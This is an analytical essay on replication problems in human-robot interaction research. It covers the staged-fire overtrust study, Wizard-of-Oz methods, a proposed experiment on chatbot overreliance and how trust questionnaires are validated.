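Researchers who want to repeat a human-robot interaction experiment need the robot, whereas psychologists can usually repeat a reaction-time experiment on an ordinary computer. A mass-produced robot is the easiest to match, but it may be expensive and difficult to modify. Robot kits are more adaptable, though two laboratories may assemble the same kit differently. Researchers who build their own robots seldom publish assembly instructions, and there may be only one such robot. People who study chatbots have a similar problem when a developer replaces the model before the study is published.

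A second team needs the original software as well as the right robot. Gunes and colleagues cite a check of the 800 papers from a large robotics conference in 2017. Only 16 referred to source code that the checkers could get to run, and 15 of those needed extensive extra work. The check is old and covers robotics in general, so HRI may do better now. A team that has to write its own code may end up with a robot that pauses longer before answering or turns its head at a different moment, and participants respond to such differences. A direct replication then becomes partly a conceptual one, often without anyone knowing exactly what has changed.

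Many papers also leave out information. Most of the meta-analyses in *Crisis Ahead?* reported that studies were missing effect sizes, confidence intervals, means or variances, and some meta-analyses had to drop studies because of gaps and inconsistencies. Someone repeating an experiment needs much more, including the script, the rules for excluding participants and what the experimenter did when the robot broke down. Strait's team shared its hardware requirements, the layout of the room and its analysis code.

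HRI researchers still recruit participants mostly from a narrow group. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), which studied how people react to a robot that keeps failing, had 54 participants aged 18 to 39 in a laboratory at the University of Melbourne. Most were students or university staff, and 39 were women and 14 were men. If a laboratory in another rich country repeats the study with its own students and gets the same result, readers will have more reason to trust the finding for students, but they will know little more about how retired people or warehouse workers would react.

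None of the 54 participants had worked with robots before, which is a separate limitation. *Crisis Ahead?* points out that many participants in past studies were meeting a robot for the first time and knew robots only from science fiction. As robots become common, some of those results may no longer replicate, even if they were correct at the time. If a replication fails 15 years later, researchers can't tell from that failure whether the effect faded or never existed. They should therefore repeat important studies soon.

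Journals and conferences give researchers little reason to repeat each other's experiments. Gunes and colleagues, who have served on many of the field's committees, think reviewers favor new ideas, positive results and physical robots. A failed replication is neither new nor positive, and it also lacks a physical robot if the team couldn't get the original and used videos or a simulation instead. This preference hurts laboratories with little money the most, although repeating a known study would be a good way for them to enter the field.

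### Remedies so far

The main HRI conference introduced a reproducibility theme in 2020. The organizers invited papers that repeated earlier work, including failed attempts, as well as software and other materials that would make repetition easier. Strait's study was among the papers they accepted. Gunes and colleagues, who ran the theme, were encouraged but noted that authors used reproducibility terms inconsistently, few had repeated a study exactly, and nobody had tried to reproduce design or qualitative work.

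Progress on reporting has been slower. *BPM-HRI* (Holthaus, Hernández García and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2023 proposal for formal reporting and a 2025 evaluation of a form for authors to describe their studies. A standards group at the engineering association IEEE is also writing a recommended practice for HRI studies with human participants. Yet Holthaus and colleagues write that the field lacks easy access to standardized reporting guidelines. They planned a half-day workshop at the March 2026 conference to start drafting a white paper on the subject. Two related workshops in 2025 had attracted about 30 people each. A form would be easy to adopt, and conferences could require it. It would help future replicators, but it can't recover details missing from earlier papers.

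The most ambitious proposal is Many Robots, modeled on psychology's Many Labs projects, in which many laboratories run the same study and pool their data. Its organizers began with a workshop, IEEE RO-MAN's *Towards Conducting Non-Trivial, Multi-Site Replication Studies of Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2024). IEEE RO-MAN's *Best Practices for Enabling Reproducible & Replicable Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a second. By then the organizers had identified four questions: which studies to repeat, which robots to use, how to get many laboratories to join and how to persuade the original authors to cooperate. The second workshop was about the first question, so the project was still some way from running a study.

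The organizers want the community to choose studies for their theoretical or practical value, because critics had accused similar projects elsewhere of picking studies that were famous or easy to run. This is a sensible way to test the field's most important ideas, but a poor way to estimate how often HRI findings replicate, since important findings may be more or less reliable than the rest. To estimate the replication rate, the project would need to draw some of its studies at random.

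### An unknown replication rate

The 2024 workshop's organizers wrote that the size of HRI's replicability problem was "yet unknown", and it still is. *Crisis Ahead?* covers four attempts that used a physical or virtual robot, counting the robot-trust series as one. Only the joint Simon study succeeded, a rate of 25% with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to 81%. Five other attempts succeeded: Bejarano and Williams, the caregiver study, the two experiments on social cognition and the European hidden-driver study. Including them raises the rate to six out of nine, or 67%, with an interval from 30% to 93%. The apparent rate therefore depends heavily on which studies are counted, and a more thorough search would change it again.

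Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the attempts were a random sample of HRI findings. Researchers often repeat a study because they doubt it, which lowers the success rate. They may also leave failed attempts unpublished, which raises it, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

The replication rate also depends on what counts as success. Suppose an original study with 42 people gives d = 0.70, and a repeat with 400 people gives d = 0.25. The repeat succeeds by one common criterion, because its result is significant and in the same direction. It fails by another, because its 95% confidence interval, about 0.05 to 0.45, excludes the original estimate. It succeeds by a third, because the original's much wider interval, about 0.08 to 1.32, includes 0.25. A study of replications in the social and behavioral sciences, published in *Nature* in 2026, compared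 thirteen such criteria and found success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. A future HRI project should therefore choose its criterion before it sees the data, and readers of a single headline percentage will need to check which criterion it uses.

A less demanding test, which requires no new participants, is to rerun a team's own code on its data and check whether the results match the numbers in the paper. Researchers call this computational reproducibility, and *On the Computational Reproducibility of Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) examines it in a neighboring field whose methods overlap with HRI's. A similar check of HRI papers would cover only those with shared data and code, and researchers who share these are probably more careful than the rest. A finding that passes this test can still be false, since repeating the same analysis on the same data would also reproduce a false positive.

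The best evidence on HRI's replication rate is therefore still indirect. In psychology's project to repeat 100 studies, findings from social psychology replicated less often than findings from cognitive psychology. The few attempts to repeat robot experiments roughly fit that pattern. The joint Simon effect, which is measured by reaction times, appeared at three sites, while the effects on politeness and the original robot-trust findings mostly did not replicate. Bejarano and Williams's result is an exception, and with so few cases the pattern could easily be a coincidence. But much of HRI studies trust, liking and other social responses, so it would be surprising if its findings were much more reliable than social psychology's.

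## A staged fire in which people followed a robot

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) at the Georgia Institute of Technology set off a smoke alarm and watched where people went, whereas most of the trust experiments described so far asked people to rate a robot. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* reports that all 26 people in the main experiment followed a robot's directions during the apparent emergency, although half of them had watched the same robot perform badly a few minutes earlier.

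### What happened in the building

According to Georgia Tech's press release, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the volunteers, mostly college students, followed a brightly colored robot to a conference room. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side and was steered by a hidden researcher. Participants received $10 and did not know an emergency was coming, according to Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. The robot led 13 of them straight to the room and the other 13 by a roundabout route, which included entering the wrong room and circling twice.

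Each participant then closed the door, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the participant opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit with red LEDs and pointing its white arms toward an exit at the back of the building. All 26 participants went where the robot pointed instead of toward the door they had come in by, which had exit signs.

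The team had expected people to ignore the robot after seeing it get lost, so they ran small follow-ups with 16 more people to find out what would stop them from following it. For some, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said that it had broken down. For six others, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room with no visible exit. Most of those six still did not leave the way they had come in. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the team's conclusion that only errors during the emergency stopped anyone from following.

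Robinette gave R&D World the totals for all 42 people: 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three used the marked exit. Since the 37 include everyone in the main experiment, 11 of the 16 people in the follow-ups must have followed. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018), a later paper by three of the researchers, gives a slightly different count, in which 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail "followed or stood by" it. The one-person difference hardly matters, but it is a mistake to count waiting as following, because someone who stands next to a robot that is pointing into a dark room may be confused.

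Afterwards, most participants said the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would have programmed it to lead people astray. When the researchers asked whether they had trusted it, 81% said that following it meant they had. Few had noticed the exit sign. Several dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and others said they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger.

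### Whether following the robot was trust

Small samples are less of a problem here than in the studies of trust ratings. All 26 people followed the robot, which puts the 95% lower limit on the true rate at about 89%, so nearly everyone in this situation would probably follow it. The result for people who had seen the robot fail is less certain, because 13 out of 13 is compatible with about a fifth of such people refusing. Interpreting the behavior is harder than estimating how common it is.

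Wagner and colleagues define trust as a belief that someone else will act to reduce a risk that one has taken. In their model, following the robot is an act of trust only if the person ranks the possible outcomes in this order:

follow a robot that guides well > take the known exit > follow a robot that guides badly

A participant who thinks the fire is fake expects to go home unharmed with $10 in all three cases, and so sees no risk in following the robot. A participant who has forgotten about the marked exit has no second option to consider. Neither is trusting the robot by the team's definition. Wagner and colleagues accept this, and write that whether trust was involved at all is "open to debate".

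The answers of the 81% who said they trusted the robot are not conclusive, since the team suspects that they inferred their trust from what they had just done. People also use the word "trust" loosely. In an earlier study by the same group, 128 people read short stories and judged whether a character's choice showed trust. When a story did not meet the definition, for example because the character had no real choice, people still called it trust in about a third of their answers.

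Even if the participants trusted the robot, they may not have trusted it too much. In the main experiment the robot pointed to a real exit, and the smoke was in the hallway they had come in by, which gave them a good reason to go another way. A robot that gets lost on the way to a conference room might still guide people correctly to a fire exit. Only the dark-room follow-up, which had six participants, sent people somewhere clearly bad.

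Another possible explanation is demand characteristics, which are cues in a study that lead participants to act on what the researchers seem to want instead of on their own judgment. The researchers had said that they were testing the robot's ability to guide people, and following it had been the participants' job ten minutes earlier. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the team itself suggested that people may have followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, found that about half of their participants kept doing a tedious task at a robot's direction even after saying that they wanted to stop. They suggest that obedience depends on how much authority people think the robot has. In a university building, some of that authority presumably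 comes from the researchers.

Someone who believes the fire is real could still follow the robot because they trust the experimenters, perhaps rightly. They might reason that a university would not put a dangerous robot in its hallway, which is close to what participants said about its programming.

Wagner and colleagues note that people followed the robot whether or not they found the experiment realistic. This seems to count against the explanation that they followed it because they didn't believe the emergency was real. But everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, so comparing participants couldn't show what made people more or less likely to follow. The team would have learned more from a harder choice that split the participants, or from a group that met a human guide or an ordinary sign pointing to the back exit, which could have shown whether the effect was specific to robots.

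### Virtual fires and other buildings

Ecological validity is how closely a study's setting resembles the one its conclusions are about. The staged fire has more of it than most HRI experiments, since it had a physical robot, smoke and an alarm that people did not expect. But the participants were alone, and real evacuees are often in crowds. Evacuees also tend to leave by the door they came in through, which nobody in the main experiment did. Either people followed the robot despite a strong habit, or the staged fire never triggered that habit.

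The same team had earlier found the opposite result online. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes virtual maze experiments in which participants chose whether to use a robot guide. In one version, they had 30 seconds to get out or their character would die. After one round with a bad guide, the number choosing the robot fell by 50%, and their stated trust fell by about as much. In another version, they could earn a $1 bonus for speed, and use of the robot fell by only 30%. Some people in that version kept following a robot they said they didn't trust, because it seemed better than no guidance.

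The team also built a virtual office, where a robot got lost on the way to a meeting and then offered to help in an emergency. According to Wagner's slides, 114 people took part. Many of those who had seen the robot get lost turned down its help, unlike the people in the real building. *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) suggests that real danger makes people rely on a robot more, perhaps because they can hand over responsibility. This is possible, but many people in the real building did not feel in danger. A simpler explanation is that the virtual robot asked people whether they wanted its help, which reminded them that they could say no, while the real robot just pointed. The participants also differed, since the online ones were 32 years old on average and had no experimenter nearby.

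Ullrich and colleagues' own experiment asked 110 people to imagine leaving their cat with a feeding robot during a four-week safari. Each day they chose between going on a trip and checking on the cat. They checked less and less as the robot kept working. In the fourth week, it failed on three consecutive days. Even after 21 days without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 13% a day, so people who stopped checking were taking a real risk. But the cat was imaginary, and they might have acted differently with their own.

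A study of dormitory security avoided one of these difficulties because the students did not know they were in an experiment. Wagner and colleagues report that a robot waited outside a locked dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Groups let it in about 70% of the time, and about 80% of individuals did when it appeared to be delivering food. Fifteen people thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. Demand characteristics can't explain this, so people do sometimes defer to robots against their own suspicions. But holding a door open is an ordinary courtesy, and people may do it without thinking much about who or what is asking.

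Evidence from other evacuations is mixed. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) mentions another laboratory's test in which about 12% of evacuees followed a physical robot. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, 2023) reports that people in simulations often follow the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. The 100% figure therefore probably depends a good deal on each person having been alone with the robot.

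Laboratory and simulated studies agree better on some questions than on others. *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities* (2016), from the same research program, tested whether people understand a robot's signals. Wagner's slides describe consistent results from 196 people who saw a virtual robot, 128 who saw a real one remotely and 48 who encountered one in person. In *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings* (2024), Hümmer, Riedelbauch and Henrich had 29 people assemble blocks with a robot arm, some in a laboratory and some in a web browser. Dragging a block with a mouse is faster than picking one up by hand, so the team used a traffic light to equalize the pace. People made similar decisions in both settings, although a study this small could only have detected large differences.

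It makes sense that people would read a signal or plan an assembly in much the same way on a screen as in person. Fear, politeness and the presence of a large machine are harder to simulate, and they may determine whether someone follows a robot in a fire. Wagner complains that researchers in many areas of HRI assume ecological validity, and argues that real-world experiments should back up simulated ones. But real-world experiments are hard to stage, and his group has since turned to virtual reality, as *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes. A headset may make a fire feel more real than a browser does, but participants will still know that they can leave the simulation at any time.

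### A chatbot experiment with money at stake

People who use language models also have to decide when to follow a machine that sometimes fails. To find out how often people act on its mistakes, researchers have to observe when people follow it. They also need to know the system's error rate to judge whether people relied on it too much.

In a study at the University of California, Merced, people made simulated life-or-death decisions with advice from an AI. Murray, writing for the university, reports that about two thirds changed their minds when the AI disagreed with them, although the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong. The advice was actually random, but participants may have assumed that researchers wouldn't give them useless advice, and no real lives were at stake.

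The overall rate at which people accept advice can also mislead. Suppose half of a system's advice is wrong. Someone who accepts 70% of the good advice and 70% of the bad can't tell them apart. Someone who accepts 95% of the good and 45% of the bad tells them apart fairly well, but also accepts 70% overall. TRR 318, a research center at Paderborn University, describes a 2025 study that measured this ability. Telling people to be skeptical hardly changed how they used the advice, though they noticed and reacted when the AI began to make more errors.

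A chatbot experiment could combine a known error rate with a real cost. Each participant would receive a fixed fee plus £20, and make 40 choices between two energy tariffs for a described household. A chatbot would recommend one, and the participant could accept the recommendation or pay 10p to see a full calculation of both bills. Each wrong choice would cost £1, and participants would keep whatever was left of the £20. They would see after every choice whether it was right. The chatbot would be wrong 5% of the time for half the participants and 30% of the time for the rest. Checking is worth the money whenever the error rate is above 10%, which is the price of a check divided by the cost of a mistake.

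| Chatbot's error rate | Cost of never checking | Cost of always checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% (2 of 40) | £2 | £4 |
| 30% (12 of 40) | £12 | £4 |

The main measure would be how often people checked during the last 20 choices, after they had time to learn how reliable the chatbot was. People with the 5% chatbot would be right to check rarely, but people with the 30% chatbot would be overrelying on it if they did the same. If both groups checked equally often, people would be ignoring the chatbot's record, as participants in the staged fire seemed to ignore the robot's. Researchers could also see whether people checked wrong recommendations more often than right ones, which would mean something in the replies had made them suspicious.

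The design addresses some rival explanations. The 10p button makes the alternative obvious, and losing £1 is a small but real loss. Half of each group would see the same recommendations labeled only "suggested answer", to test whether the chatbot itself matters. With 64 people in each of the four resulting groups, or 256 in all, the study would have 80% power to detect a medium difference between any two.

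Staging would still cause problems. To control the error rate, the researchers would have a language model write the replies in advance and then select right and wrong ones, so participants couldn't ask follow-up questions. Some would guess that the researchers had planted the errors, and would check more than they do at home. The researchers should ask about this at the end, but they couldn't fully correct for it. The button is also a constant reminder to check, which ordinary chatbots lack. For both reasons, the experiment would probably underestimate how often people accept a chatbot's mistakes about their own energy bills. Its results would be weak evidence about medical advice, where people have much more to lose and often have no calculation to check.

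## Robots secretly controlled by people

A hidden researcher steered the robot in the staged fire, so the people who followed it were relying on someone they couldn't see. HRI researchers call this a Wizard-of-Oz study and the hidden operator the wizard, after the man behind the screen in L. Frank Baum's novel. The method lets a team test a robot that it can't yet build. It also adds a second person to the experiment, and many papers report very little about the wizard.

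### What the wizard perceives, decides and does

The method comes from software design. *Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud* (Pettersson and Wik, 2014) traces the name "Wizard of Oz" to J. F. Kelley, who in 1983 described building a calendar program that people could operate in ordinary language. At first a person did the language processing, and code later replaced that person. In another experiment from the same year, participants dictated to a "listening typewriter". A hidden typist typed what they said, and the system replaced any word outside a fixed vocabulary with a row of X's, as a real speech recognizer might have done.

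In a more recent test of a museum tour-guide robot, visitors spoke to the robot, whose camera and microphone sent pictures and sound to a laptop. The wizard worked out what each visitor wanted and picked an answer from a list of prepared phrases for the robot to speak. Researchers running such a test have to decide how much the wizard can see and hear, what rules the wizard follows in choosing an answer, and which answers are on the list. A wizard need not run the whole robot, and in this test the wizard replaced only the speech recognition.

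Researchers can easily give the wizard, the person secretly controlling the robot, too much information. A wizard who can hear a visitor's tone of voice or see them glance at the door knows things that the finished robot may not. Pettersson and Wik describe a language-training project that, after a few months, stopped letting the wizard watch or listen to the test room. The wizard could then follow only the participant's mouse, because a real program would have had no other input.

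Participants usually hear that the machine works by itself, and learn about the wizard only in the debriefing.

### What papers report about the wizard

*Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* (Riek, 2012) reviewed 54 Wizard of Oz experiments published between 2001 and 2011. Wizards handled speech and language in 72.2% of them and non-verbal behavior in 48.1%. Researchers limited what the wizard could make the robot do in 90.7% of the experiments, but limited what the wizard could perceive in 11%. Two experiments (3.7%) reported measuring the wizard's errors, and 5.4% reported training the wizard beforehand.

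The last two figures depend on what authors reported, so actual practice may have been better, and the review is now old. But readers of the other 52 experiments can't tell how often the wizard pressed the wrong button. The difference between 90.7% and 11% is probably more serious. Even with only twenty prepared sentences, a robot's responses will reflect human judgment of timing and relevance if a person who hears every hesitation is choosing among them. Participants' reactions may not carry over to a robot that relies on a microphone and a transcript.

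Riek proposed a list of questions for authors to answer in their papers, including how many wizards there were, who they were, whether they knew the hypothesis, how much training they had, how the researchers dealt with deliberate and accidental errors, and whether participants found the simulation convincing. *Too good to be true* (2024), a study of why people refuse free gifts from a robot, follows the list. It discloses that the only wizard was the main researcher, who knew the hypotheses, had practiced in a pilot study and followed a detailed script. The disclosure alerts readers to the risk that a wizard who hopes for a refusal might pause a little too long before the offer, even though a script can fix the robot's words.

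Timing is hard to control even when the wizard has no stake in the result. For *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications*, Schlögl, Doherty and Luz (2024) interviewed 20 researchers and designers who had used the method. The most common problem was delays caused by the wizard, which nine of them named, and seven named the difficulty of keeping the wizard hidden. In *Managing Consistency in Wizard of Oz Studies*, Schlögl, Doherty and Luz (2013) analyzed three earlier studies and found that the time wizards gave participants to read one message before sending the next varied significantly both within and between studies. Practice improves speed more than consistency, according to the thesis *Supporting Wizard of Oz experimentation for language technology applications*.

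Some teams split the wizard's job between people. In pilot trials for *Laying Down the Yellow Brick Road* (2017), one wizard struggled to talk for a robot and drive it at the same time, so the team used two. Splitting the work makes each part easier, but the two wizards have to act like one robot. Pettersson and Wik accept that wizards will vary, and advise anyone who can't tolerate variation to use a programmed prototype.

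### One robot with three sets of controls

Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira (2026), in *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, measured how much the wizard's equipment affects what people think of a robot. They used Furhat, a robotic head with a face projected onto a mask. Each of 25 users had three five-minute conversations with it about ethical dilemmas, such as whether courts should have robot judges. Five wizards each operated the robot for five users. The wizards all had some performing experience, for example in theater or stand-up comedy, and had an hour to practice with the controls.

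In the first condition, the wizard watched the user through a fixed camera, read an automatic transcript of the user's speech, and clicked buttons to make the robot say prepared sentences in a synthetic voice. The second condition was the same except that the wizard also heard live sound from the user's microphone. In the third, the wizard wore a virtual-reality headset, saw and heard the user through the robot, and spoke freely. The robot relayed the wizard's voice and copied their gaze and facial expressions.

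| | Transcript only | Live sound added | Virtual reality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean overall rating of the robot, out of 5 | 2.78 | 3.29 | 3.83 |
| Delay before the robot replied | 6.70 s | 2.69 s | 2.27 s |
| Speaker changes at which the robot interrupted the user | 18% | 14% | 6% |
| Time the user spent speaking | 93 s | 106 s | 123 s |

The first two columns give the cleaner comparison because the robot had the same voice and sentences in both conditions. Users rated it half a point higher when the wizard could hear them, and it replied four seconds sooner. Several wizards said that the transcripts contained mistakes and made it hard to judge when to answer, and two felt rude for interrupting. So what the wizard can perceive, which most of the studies in Riek's review did not constrain, can change a robot's ratings considerably without any change to the robot.

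The virtual-reality result is harder to interpret because several things changed at once. The robot spoke with a natural human voice only in this condition. It could also say anything the wizard thought of, and it showed the wizard's facial expressions. Speed probably doesn't explain the extra half point, since reply delays did not differ significantly between the second and third conditions. The robot's rating for human-likeness rose the most, from 2.76 to 3.69, while its rating for intelligence rose only from 3.61 to 3.95, as one would expect if the voice accounted for much of the improvement. The paper appears to have swapped two of its pairwise comparisons for human-likeness, so the condition means are more reliable.

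When the researchers asked at the end whether a human could have been controlling any of the systems, 42% of users pointed to the virtual-reality version, and just over half of those mentioned the voice. Miniota and colleagues want more studies to use such interfaces because they think robots controlled this way resemble future robots more than robots controlled with buttons do. They may be right, but users who suspect that they are talking to a person are partly rating that person. Other researchers have built systems that convert a wizard's speech into a synthetic voice almost immediately. Adding a condition with a converted voice would show how much of the gain came from the voice and how much from the wizard's freedom to say anything.

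### Why five wizards are a small sample

The study had 25 users but only five wizards. Users who had the same wizard all experienced that wizard's quickness, sense of humor and habits with the buttons, so their ratings probably resemble one another. Statisticians call this clustering, and correct for it in the same way as for repeated ratings from one person. If each wizard serves m users, and ratings from users of the same wizard correlate at ρ, the sample is worth its actual size divided by

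design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five users per wizard and an illustrative correlation of 0.1 between the results of users who share a wizard, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4. The 25 users therefore give as much information as 25 / 1.4 ≈ 18 independent users. If the correlation were 0.3, they would be equivalent to about 11.

Recruiting more users for the same wizards soon adds little information. If conversations run by the same wizard have a correlation of 0.1, five wizards serving 100 users each would produce 500 conversations with about as much information as 46 independent ones, and adding users could never raise that figure above 50. With 25 wizards serving 20 users each, the 500 conversations would provide about as much information as 172 independent ones. A study with one wizard, like the one on free gifts, can't be used to estimate the correlation because it has no second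 wizard for comparison.

The formula applies to a robot's average rating, or to a comparison in which different wizards run different versions of the robot. Differences between wizards affect the comparison of the three interfaces less, because each user had the same wizard all three times, so a wizard's general charm cancels out. But some wizards may be especially good in virtual reality and others better with buttons, and those differences don't cancel out. The wizards did differ in their preferences. Two said they would choose virtual reality for a topic they knew well and the buttons with live sound for one they didn't.

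The statistical analysis accounted for some wizards getting higher ratings overall, but apparently not for some being better with one interface than another, so its p-values may be too small. A cruder check is to count how many wizards did better with each of two interfaces. If neither interface were really better, the same one would still do better for all five wizards 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 6% of the time, so this test can't reach the .05 threshold with only five wizards.

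The main result is credible despite these limitations, because the differences are large and a seven-second silence would annoy almost anyone. But the limitations make it harder to predict precisely what would happen with other wizards, particularly those without stage experience.

### When a capable model already exists

Kelley used a person because no program could do the job. Language models can now hold a conversation about robot judges or flight times, so a researcher who wants to know how people respond to a chatbot can usually give them a chatbot. Thill (2026), in *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable*, argues that HRI researchers had largely forgotten the method's original purpose, which was for developers to replace each part of the wizard's job with code until the wizard was no longer needed. Without that goal, Thill thinks, researchers can act out any scenario they like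 and never build the abilities it requires. Riek's figures fit this complaint, since researchers reported using the method as part of an iterative process in only 24.1% of the experiments. But some researchers use the method to answer a question about people, and those studies don't need to end in a working robot.

One remaining use of hidden operators is to hold a machine's behavior constant. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested whether a chatbot's description changes how people judge it. They hired five customer-support workers to pose as a travel-booking bot. Some participants read that the bot was modeled on a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", others read that it was modeled on a "shrewd travel executive" or a trained professional, and a control group got no description. The workers didn't know which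 description a participant had seen, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a new condition for each participant.

People who had read one of the unflattering descriptions were more willing to use the bot again. They averaged 4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.42 for people who had expected a competent bot, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. This is probably because the bot exceeded low expectations and fell short of high ones. The wizards didn't know which description each participant had read, so they can't have caused the difference by trying harder for some participants. This is much better than using a single wizard who knows the hypothesis. Still, a team could now run the same experiment by describing one language model to participants in several ways, and would also learn about a real system.

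A model is less suitable when every participant has to get exactly the same message. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) studied whether people adopt a machine's moral judgments. Participants believed an autonomous AI was doing the same task as they were, but a hidden human assistant was playing recorded messages in a robotic voice, in a fixed order. A live model might have worded its argument differently for each person or reached a different verdict. The assistant did little, though, and software could probably have played the recordings too.

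Hidden human operators, or "wizards", are more useful for studying behavior that no available system shows. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), 14 people thought aloud while exploring a data dashboard with what they believed was an AI assistant. A researcher watched their shared screens, listened, decided when to step in and sent messages through the Zoom chat. The aim was to find out what people want from an assistant that speaks up without being asked, before building one. The study made no claim about whether the interventions worked, which is sensible because it had only 14 participants and a human decided when to interrupt.

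Researchers may also want a system to behave in ways that a company would avoid, such as upsetting customers. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, collected 2,148 written customer-service conversations from 179 people, with human operators ("wizards") posing as an autonomous agent. The wizards were instructed to steer each conversation toward a positive, neutral or negative ending. They clearly could make people unhappy, but the conversations they tried to end positively finished much like the neutral ones, so using a human operator doesn't guarantee the effect that an experiment calls for.

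In all these studies, participants reacted to a person's performance, so the results don't show how often a real model would behave that way. Khadpe's wizards had a database of hotels and flights, and when a question went beyond it they said they didn't have the information, whereas a language model might invent a hotel. Labat and colleagues mention that Air Canada lost a small-claims case over false information its chatbot had given a passenger about bereavement fares. Researchers can tell a wizard to make such mistakes, but they have to know beforehand which mistakes the model makes, how often, and how confidently it words them. Some of the people Schlögl and colleagues interviewed also found it hard to simulate poor performance convincingly.

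Suppose a developer wants to know whether people check a chatbot's answers more often when it admits to being unsure. A wizard could insert the admission at chosen points, and the study could show that people do check more. The developer would still have to test whether the model admits uncertainty when it is wrong, and a benchmark is much better for that. If the model admits it at the wrong times, users might learn to ignore it, and the wizard study would have overestimated how often they check.

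Kelley's procedure could help connect the two kinds of evidence. As Thill explains, code that replaced part of the wizard's work was not supposed to make the overall system perform worse, so each replacement was also a test. A team could run the same protocol with wizards for half the participants and a model for the rest. If people reacted differently to the model, the transcripts might show what the wizards did that the model didn't. Researchers can also take intermediate approaches, such as using a language model as the wizard or altering a model internally to change one behavior.

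### Deceived participants and tired wizards

Wizard-of-Oz studies usually involve lying to people until the debriefing. Miniota's participants could meet their wizard at that point. Pettersson and Wik cite a team whose participants showed no resentment when they learned the truth, but that research was mild, and people might react differently after an uncomfortable experiment. These studies may also leave children with a lasting false idea of what computers can understand. Privacy is a particular problem with a fake chatbot, because people may type things to a machine that they wouldn't tell a stranger.

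Deception can also distort the results if it fails for some participants. Khadpe's team asked people how they thought the system worked, without hinting at a human operator. Thirteen suspected one, mostly because a wizard had made a typo or taken too long, and the team excluded them, leaving 140. The proportion is far lower than Miniota's 42%, but Miniota's participants were asked directly about human control, which may itself have prompted suspicion. Excluding people after random assignment could also remove more people from one group than from another, because someone told to expect a toddler-like system may be more likely to suspect a human when it gives fluent travel advice.

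Researchers may not always need to lie to participants about who controls the robot. In *Questioning Wizard of Oz* (Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues, 2022), 29 adults played Connect 4 with help from a robot that a wizard controlled. The robot told some of them the truth, told others that it was fully autonomous, and told the rest nothing about how it was controlled. Its statements had little apparent effect on what people believed. Of the 11 who heard the truth, three thought that a human was in control, three thought that the robot was autonomous and five were unsure.

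Nasir and colleagues found no significant differences in how the three groups rated the robot, and suggest that in some settings the wizard may not need to hide. But with 9 to 11 people per group, the study had less than a 20% chance of detecting a medium difference between any two groups. Some behavior did differ. When the robot asked participants to prove that they were human, they made more effort if it had claimed to be autonomous (p = .039). Older design studies also offer some support for openness. In one that Pettersson and Wik describe, users knew about the wizard and still spoke to the simulated system as though it were separate from the person running it. Nasir's experiment is worth repeating with more people, because if openness makes little difference, researchers have no good reason to deceive participants.

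The work can also be hard on the wizards. *Wizard of Awwws* examines studies that use a robot to create awkward or confrontational situations, and points out that ethics boards consider the risk to participants but generally not to the people running the experiment. Labat's wizards, for example, had to upset customers on purpose. In Miniota's study, the interface that users liked best was the most tiring to operate. The wizards rated its workload at 4.04, compared with 3.18 and 3.09 for the two button interfaces, and one felt overwhelmed by the effort of performing.

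A tired wizard also makes more mistakes, so the last participant of the day may meet a slower and clumsier robot than the first. Researchers can limit the number of sessions per day and log every reply delay to see whether the robot slows down. They can also rotate among several wizards, which lets each one rest and gives the study a larger sample of wizards.

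## Questionnaires that measure trust in machines

HRI researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate a dozen or more statements about a robot and averaging the answers. In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) checked whether the statements make sense to the people who rate them. In addition to the usual seven-point scale, people could answer either that a statement did not apply to this robot or that it did not apply to robots in general. Many people chose one of these answers for statements such as "This robot is principled".

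In the first study, 78 people watched an online video that retold the staged fire in text, with a picture of the robot. Each person then completed one of four sets of items, so only 16 to 21 people completed each set. Two sets came from the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), one on whether the robot is capable and reliable and the other on whether it is sincere and ethical. The other two were the Reliance Intention Scale, which measures willingness to depend on the robot, and the Trust Perception Scale-HRI, on which people estimate how often the robot will do various things.

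On average, people marked 34.3% of the sincerity and ethics items as not applicable to any robot, compared with 6.7% of the capability items and none of the items in the other two questionnaires. Nearly half of the 21 people marked "principled" this way, and nine marked "truthful". Some items seemed wrong only for this robot. For example, eight people said "can be confided in" didn't apply to it, which is reasonable for a machine that doesn't understand speech.

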